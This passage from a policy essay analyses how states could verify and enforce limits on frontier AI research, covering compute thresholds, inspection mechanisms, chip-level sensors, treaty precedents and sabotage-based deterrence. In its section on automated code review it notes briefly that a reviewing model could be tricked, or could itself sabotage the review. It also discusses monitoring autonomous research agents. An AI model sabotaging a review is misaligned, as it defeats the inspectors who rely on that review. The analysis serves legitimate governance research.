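Strict national laws may also drive research abroad. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 let scientists work only with embryonic stem cells imported from lines that existed on 1 January of that year. Violators faced up to three years in prison. German scientists worried that they could be charged for joining projects abroad that used newer cells. In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off date to May 2007 and limited the criminal penalties to work done in Germany. This eased the scientists' worry, but it also let them legally do research abroad that was a crime in Germany.

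An AI law could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and apply to citizens wherever they work. It could also forbid companies from moving model weights or restricted methods to countries outside the agreement. Neither rule would stop a foreign researcher from leaving with what she remembers, and a ban on emigration would be unacceptable in a free country. But researchers would have fewer places to go as more countries adopted the limit. A frontier laboratory also needs tens of thousands of chips, which are harder to move than people.

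In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a national limit could also slow China. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to use for distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They therefore think it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them later through international agreement. This gives Congress a reason not to wait for Beijing, though the effect on China would fade as Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

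## Verifying that restricted research has stopped

A government cannot tell from a rival's national law whether restricted research there has stopped. Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. For a large training run, much of the evidence is physical. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Research can leave far less visible evidence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher admitted that verifying a ban on AI research "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the plan's weak points.

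### How little hardware an experiment can need

The best evidence on how much compute it takes to develop new methods is Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models that Meta and DeepSeek built on. For each innovation, he went back to the original paper, added up the compute used to train every model in the inventors' experiments, and noted how much hardware they had. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps. Scher's figure of about half for a cap of eight H100s comes from this count. About half also needed less total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 (roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP).

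Eight H100s reach that total in a little under four days. Each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so eight perform at most 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the useful rate is 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Dividing 10<sup>21</sup> by this rate gives about 312,000 seconds. One server with eight H100s could therefore carry out about 100 projects of that size in a year.

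Some important discoveries needed even less compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which the same server would finish in three and a half hours. Its inventors used one machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of an H100. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute in total, because they were faster ways to get the same result from a calculation and could be tested without training a whole model. A few of these did need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run among chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

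The trend is better for inspectors. Among innovations that used significant compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold each year and the hardware capacity about twofold. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take the capacity of around 1,000 H100s. But researchers may have used more chips partly because they had more, and under a cap they would economise. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at scale, post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, so they are only a rough guide to what somebody could discover on a small cluster.

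A cluster of that size would be very hard for inspectors to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks. The last row of the table extends the paper's figures to Barnett's eight chips.

| H100s | Power | What an observer can see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
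| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 8 | 8 kW | Nothing distinctive |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records help too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. Most are probably used for ordinary work in companies and universities, but no inspectorate could visit them all.

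### Possible violators and 28 ways to check on them

Because small experiments are hard to spot, Scher gives people at least as much attention as hardware in his June 2026 paper, the fullest study so far of how to verify limits on research. He considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with good security and its own hidden data centres, as the Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons after joining a treaty against them. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although inspectors would know where to find it and such companies generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue restricted research out of conviction, but Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through an entirely new approach to AI, if at all.

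Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading models, then raised the figure to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If a team of inspectors interviewed two researchers a day for 250 days a year, ten teams could interview all 5,000 contributors once a year, and 140 teams could interview everyone who attends the conferences. That would be a large programme, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

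Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms, which he groups by what they would watch.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; public emphasis on compliance by leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on staff computers; checks on the use of chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; records that inspectors can request; tests of models for unexplained gains; controlled workplaces |
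| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for novel methods; monitoring of what models are working on; review of training data; classification of chip activity; restriction to approved models |
| Spread of the means to do research (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing the spread of such AI; keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. Education and public statements by leaders, for example, make violations less likely but don't reveal them. Several others are cheap and have obvious precedents. A laboratory could have five employees from different departments regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way, much as American executives certify their companies' accounts each quarter. A competent cheat would sign anyway, but more people would have to lie, and they would find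 it hard to plead ignorance later.

Search warrants need more diplomacy. Scher suggests that they could be approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country would have to accept. This would prevent a government from shielding its own laboratories, and stop a foreign rival from searching wherever it liked.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a secret project. The parties would set up a confidential channel to the inspectorate that bypasses the whistleblower's own employer and government. Inspectors would check each report against other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity records, and ask to visit if it held up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state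 project would pay no penalties, so the parties would have to fund the rewards themselves. They would also need to offer whistleblowers asylum, preferably with their whole families, because few people will report on their own government if their relatives have to stay behind.

A whistleblower can reveal what a satellite can't, including what a project is for and who ordered it. The absence of reports is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how many people would know. Suppose each of *n* people who know about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10% for ten people, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. (The 1% is invented, and a government would pick people it trusts, so a small project is probably safer than this.)

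Whistleblower channels intrude little on privacy, because inspectors learn only what people choose to tell them. A spiteful or mistaken report could still expose a company's trade secrets, so a channel should accept only evidence of violations and keep it confidential. The parties could open a channel on the day they sign the agreement.

Intelligence agencies would start with the organisations and people they already know. They could look for researchers who leave their jobs without taking new ones, companies that hire AI engineers for no clear purpose, and unusual payments for rented chips. Finding a project that nobody suspects is harder and often depends on noticing that something expected is missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A similar stop in publishing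 would be a weaker clue today, since the leading AI companies already publish few of their methods. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than weapons programmes were, because only chips and data centres have much of a physical presence.

Spying needs neither new technology nor the other side's permission. Scher and Thiergart judge that human sources such as spies, defectors and interviews could be in use in under a year. Spying invades privacy much more than whistleblowing does, though, since agencies would read the messages and track the finances of thousands of civilians, nearly all of them innocent. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. The evidence is also awkward to use, because an agency may lose its source if it reveals how it learned of a hidden laboratory, and other countries have to take its word if it doesn't.

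MIRI's draft would let inspectors track where former frontier researchers work. It also draws on a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. A similar fund would give AI researchers a reason to keep in touch with the inspectorate, and would cost very little compared with what their employers spend on chips.

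### Inside a declared laboratory

A laboratory that admits to working near the boundary is much easier to check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, usually two to a plant. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would similarly provide auditors for selected AI organisations. A resident auditor could compare the experiments on the cluster with the laboratory's registered plans and the compute it had used, attend meetings, and question staff without notice. Where AI agents run experiments overnight, the auditor could check who had approved the changes and what the agents were allowed to do. She would learn a lot about the laboratory's machines but nothing about what its staff or government did elsewhere.

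Resident auditors would also expose more secrets than any of the other leading methods. A Chinese auditor at Anthropic would see the research methods that the American government most wants to keep from China, and would still know them after a one-year limit ended. Using auditors from third countries would reduce this problem but not remove it. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that the parties could send some auditors within months. However, few people understand frontier research well enough to audit it, and the companies already employ most of them.

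Automated code review would reduce how much of a laboratory's code human inspectors see. A model that both sides trust would read all of the laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as the presence of a new training algorithm. A person would look at the code only after an alert. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 code changes a week, of which five break the rule, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes. Inspectors would then review about 105 changes a week, including four or five real violations. A small team could manage that, though most of the code it saw would be private and harmless.

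Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code, so the basic tools exist. But AI code review is not ready for this use, because inspectors cannot yet be sure that the model has seen all the code, and somebody might trick the model. A more capable model might also sabotage the review.

Scher also recommends reviewing training runs for novel methods, because this could reveal hidden research. A team might discover a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but building a powerful model with it would take many more chips, and under an agreement like MIRI's almost all large clusters would be monitored. The owner of a monitored cluster would have to submit the code for each sizeable run. Reviewers, mostly automated, would compare its methods with those already known when the limit began. MIRI's list of approved techniques would serve as the record of known methods. An unknown method would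 show that somebody had done research, and inspectors could ask where it came from.

A clean result would show only that nobody had used new methods on monitored chips. The review would miss any models that a state trained in a hidden data centre. It exposes less secret information than a resident auditor would, since software can do most of the reading, but it works only if the owner submits the code that actually ran. Inspectors have to measure what the chips are doing to confirm this.

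### When the research needs no researchers

Most of these checks depend on people doing the research. Scher points out that a secret project needs both experts and compute until AI can do the work alone, and after that it needs only compute. If three technicians looked after a building full of research agents, and each had the same 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report in any year would be about 3%. Interviews, employment records and signed statements would also lose most of their value because so few people would be involved.

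AI systems are also easy to copy, and small ones can run on a home computer. A research agent needs chips to run experiments and to think about what to try next. The thinking takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident that restricted research had stopped only if they monitored nearly every cluster in the world. The commentary on MIRI's draft considered this less urgent in August 2025, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could help much with building superintelligence. That judgement looks out of date now that METR has found that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

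Automation makes one part of inspection easier, because people have a right to private conversations but few would object to a monitor that reads everything a research agent writes. AI companies already run filters on their own models to catch users who want help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be easy to add AI research to the forbidden subjects, but hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the filter covers every conversation. Such a filter would also process ordinary users' private messages, so the parties would need to agree that it reports only restricted research.

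A stricter approach would let chips run only models from an approved list. A list of banned models would not be enough, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do and so prove that an unlisted one is harmless. Scher suggests, as an example, limiting code to 5% of new models' training data to keep them from becoming able to automate research. Such models would probably be poor at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. The rule also could not recall capable models that people have already downloaded. An agreement would therefore be much easier to verify if it came before AI could do research alone.

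### Six layers of verification

If inspectors can monitor only the chips, verification depends heavily on how well they can tell what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three human.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
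|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of the chip's own activity | The chip's owner or maker may have tampered with it |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors near the chip | Measurements such as power use, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
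| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Others find it hard to confirm |

The layers check four things: whether a declared model came from the data and code its developer declared, whether it has the properties the rules require, whether a known data centre is doing anything undeclared, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. If each layer caught half of all violations, independently of the others, all six would catch 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 98%, and the three human layers alone would catch 88%. But the human layers are not fully independent, because a government that chooses loyal staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

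The proposal deliberately deals with thousands of chips running for months, partly to leave small users alone, so its technical layers would not detect an experiment on eight chips in an office. For a limit on research, they would mainly confirm that declared laboratories were running what they said they were. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until there has been substantial progress in building and testing them.

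Engineers made some of that progress in 2026, most clearly with sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment with a probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five seconds of current readings, a program could distinguish training from both ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The method does not need the operator's cooperation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a similar method that uses the chip's built-in counters. These need no extra hardware, but an operator might falsify their readings.

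Both methods learn from examples of forbidden work, so they can miss work that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection by one such classifier fell to 43% against a disguise it had not learned. Kimpson's own method, published in late November, instead learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

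The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. With some faulty recordings, the monitor missed every hidden episode and gave the inspector no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors can partly guard against this by occasionally running known training to check that the alarm goes off. The test also used one chip and a very small model. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, so a large site would need a much lower false-alarm rate or a way of combining the signals.

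Verifying a ban on all new training would only require telling training from ordinary use. But most limits on research would allow some training and forbid the rest, and a chip probably draws much the same current whether the algorithm is old or new. Sensors can show that a laboratory ran something it had not declared, but a person or a model then has to examine the code.

Other layers are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster in a way both sides could trust, but the device is still only a schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places all the mechanisms that a treaty needs most at the research stage, including meters that count a chip's operations and proofs of what a training run did.

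Governments may first try some of the technology when enforcing export controls, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so if the answer comes back within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. A government could use this method now to check that exported chips have stayed in the country that bought them, and it could later be used under an AI agreement to check that declared chips have not moved.

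### What arms control inspectors are allowed to do

Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START relied heavily on national technical means, which are a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts. MIRI's draft copies the two promises in SALT I not to interfere with these means and not to hide from them. Satellites would detect a new site with 10,000 chips about as well as they detected missile launchers, but they would reveal almost nothing about the research inside it.

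The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American inspectors spend 13 years at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the factory. The equivalent at a data centre would be to monitor the power line and network cable from outside the building. Scher and colleagues think this would provide some clues, but that real assurance would also require cameras, sensors on the chips or inspectors inside.

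The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors have the advantage that they can count and weigh the material they guard. An AI inspectorate could use cameras and seals to check that nobody had moved or opened a declared server, but not to learn what the server was computing.

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rules. Its routine inspections are cooperative, in that inspectors confirm what a state has declared and, according to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, do not take an investigative approach. But any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council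 can block a request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW keeps inspectors ready. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria in response to a chemical attack on Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Governments have probably held back because a request is a public accusation, may expose the intelligence behind it, and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. After more than 29 years without a request, the first would also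 cause a diplomatic uproar.

The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice inspections routine. New START, which expired in early 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, so requesting one did not imply an accusation. An interim limit could give each party a similar quota and require it to use at least a few. The inspections would also have to be faster than the chemical ones, because a project on a few servers may leave little besides files, whereas a chemical plant leaves residues that a laboratory can detect long afterwards. Inspectors would have the best chance with a suspected data centre, which nobody can move in a few days. A small group of researchers would be the hardest to catch.

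An inspectorate can also run out of money. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's new head told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW may have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. An AI inspectorate that depended on yearly payments from Washington and Beijing would be just as vulnerable, and either government could weaken it without openly breaking the agreement. If the limit lasted only one year, the parties could fund the inspectorate in full before the limit took effect.

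## Responding when a state breaks the rule

An agreement also needs rules for responding to a breach, including one that nobody notices for years. The worst example is the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975. The convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official copies, yet after signing the treaty, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

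### The secret Soviet programme

In the early 1970s, scientists persuaded the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the country needed biological weapons. The government created Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and medicines and hid weapons laboratories among its civilian institutes. A small group in the General Staff handled the military side, according to the University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2013). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a network of 20 to 30 laboratories and at least 20 tons of dry smallpox, which the military kept in bunkers for loading into missiles.

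Part of the motive was suspicion. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which discusses a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, mentions that the Soviets believed the United States had never ended its own programme. Without inspections, neither country could prove its innocence. Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese governments to be similarly suspicious under an AI agreement, each assuming that the other is hiding chips.

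In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found that plausible. The real scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to FAS, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Biopreparat employed at least 1,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If each had a 1% chance of reporting the programme in a given year, Western governments would have received about ten reports a year. They waited some 15 years for the first detailed report, so a closed state can keep a secret much better than one would expect from that sort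 of calculation.

Pasechnik's evidence did not lead to any penalty either. Britain and the United States complained privately because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev or endanger other arms talks. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme and banned it by decree. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but Western inspectors never got into the Russian military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation since then "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

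The convention's formal remedy is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a reference article on the treaty, members have used this procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia made a discredited accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would put the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence research at risk, and would still miss a determined cheat working in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors. AI companies could raise nearly the same two objections. A state that already enjoys a treaty's benefits has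 little reason to accept inspectors later, so the parties to an interim limit should agree on verification before it takes effect.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from its plutonium plant did not match what it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power stations. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

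North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb. Later sanctions cut off most of its exports, but it has kept its weapons. Its neighbours could not safely use force because its artillery can reach Seoul, and China did not want the regime to collapse.

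MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a country that ignores an international norm. Sanctions on North Korea may have discouraged other countries from following it, but they did not undo the breach. MIRI's draft agreement tries to stop states from escaping the limits by withdrawing. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country with a few imported clusters might comply, but the United States or China would be leaving in order to use its chips, and nobody could make it give them up. A one-year limit could omit the withdrawal clause.

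### When cheating pays

A state that cares only about its own interests will cheat when

*G* > *p* × *L*,

where *G* is the gain it expects from cheating, *p* is the chance that others detect it, and *L* is what their response would cost it.

Suppose a government expects a secret training method to bring its companies $50 billion. The chance of detection is 50%, and sanctions would cost the country $200 billion. The expected cost of sanctions is therefore $100 billion, and the government complies. Now suppose the research also offers a 10% chance of permanent dominance, which the government values at $20 trillion. That chance has an expected value of $2 trillion, 20 times the expected cost of the sanctions. Even if detection were certain, sanctions would have to cost the country more than $2 trillion to deter the government. By comparison, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's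 reserves in 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine.

This calculation assumes that the cheat keeps its gain after others catch it. A response that stops the project in time, or lets the other side catch up, removes that gain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this case with two rival countries that have paused frontier AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival resumes development too, and the cheat gets only 1.0 from the race that follows. If the chance of timely detection is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*. Complying is at least as good when *q* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

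A larger gain from breaking the rule makes deterrence harder but not impossible. If an undetected breakout were worth 32 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 95% chance of timely detection by the same calculation. Gan also warns that with a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempts would still succeed. That may be acceptable when a breakout only reduces the other side's influence. If it could end in catastrophe, governments will want to stop nearly every attempt, including those by leaders who miscalculate.

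The time available to respond depends on how many chips each country owns. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a rival that has stopped. If it starts cheating a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries have kept installing chips. Detecting the cheating ten months after it began would therefore be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in. If the two countries had equal compute from the start, the country that was behind would need only 4.4 months.

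Slow government responses make this worse. In the same example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months if the other side can respond at once, and after about 11 if it needs two months to act. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. As long as compute keeps growing, the window shrinks whatever the payoffs are, so there is a reason to limit new data centres as well as research.

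The parties can also reduce the gain from cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. A credible guarantee of a share in the benefits of later AI would have roughly that effect. The model also shows that the leading country may prefer to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it, so the follower may need more attention than the leader.

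### Responses from consultation to force

The steps in the table come mostly from MIRI's draft agreement and its commentary. The likely effects are informal judgements.

| Response | What it involves | Effect on a smaller state | Effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Questions, deadlines, perhaps an inspection | Resolves honest mistakes | Resolves honest mistakes |
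| Suspension of benefits | Loss of shared compute or other rewards | Strong if it depends on foreign compute | Weak unless the deal gave it something valuable |
| Chip embargo | No new AI chips or machines to make them | Strong, but takes years | Weaker, since each has large stocks and its own industry |
| Sanctions | Limits on trade, assets and travel | Painful but often bearable | Very costly for both sides |
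| Force | Sabotage, seizure or destruction of hardware | Possible, with a risk of war | Risk of nuclear war |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Consultation is useful because many early complaints will concern borderline research, and a laboratory that stops when asked has done little harm. If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours.

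But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so either of its two initial members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by excluding both accuser and accused from the vote, but that would leave nobody to vote on a council of two. The earlier draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of 15 states approve an inspection. A two-country agreement could instead rely on inspection quotas, as New START did.

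If the council finds a breach, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The accused state could block this decision too. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better mechanism, known as snapback. Once a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could make benefits such as rented computing power lapse unless both sides renewed them every month.

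A chip embargo works best as a threat against countries that import all their chips. It leaves existing chips running, so it does little against a project that already has enough. The threat is also weaker against China because the United States already restricts Chinese chip purchases. If a deal eased those restrictions, the United States could threaten to restore them.

Force is the last step. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Article XII of the MIRI draft turns this into a legal procedure called Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, a party may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It must try other measures first, except in an emergency. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions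 under which it will stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway, and that written conditions make the threat clearer and abuse less likely. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. After those strikes Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who then could not account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could similarly end whatever access inspectors had to the rest of a country's research.

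The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor that Israel said was meant for weapons. Parties might consent in advance to strikes on each other, but their consent would not cover countries outside the agreement. Evidence can also be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Suspicions about hidden software would arise more easily than suspicions about hidden missiles, and would be harder to disprove.

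### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would use the threat of force without waiting for a treaty. One such proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state will try to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that expecting sabotage can deter states from making such bids. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of AIs doing fully automated AI research, so MAIM would enforce something close to a ban on recursive self-improvement.

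Critics doubt that a state could tell when a rival had crossed that line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country can automate its research a little at a time, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

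In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a threat can work without a precise boundary. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that boundary lies. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But the gradual acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 looks much like the case Wildeford and Delaney describe, since there was no obvious day when a rival should have intervened.

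Some also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. In war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and that security at most laboratories is poor.

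Attacking data centers would only partly enforce a limit on research. An attacker can disable a building with 100,000 chips but is much less likely to find an eight-chip experiment, and an attack cannot make researchers forget a method that worked.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it halts the work itself or rivals sabotage it, so it has little to lose by going ahead. Gan's formula gives the same result. If a cheat that is caught still gets a payoff of 2.5, the same as for complying, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7 ÷ 0.7, or 100%.

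Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the violating state would also have to spend resources protecting its project, and that refusing all demands for openness would expose its intentions and justify harsher steps. The threat then depends on punishment that goes beyond the project, which MIRI considers much more dangerous than blocking the project. The target may also threaten to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than provoke such a response.

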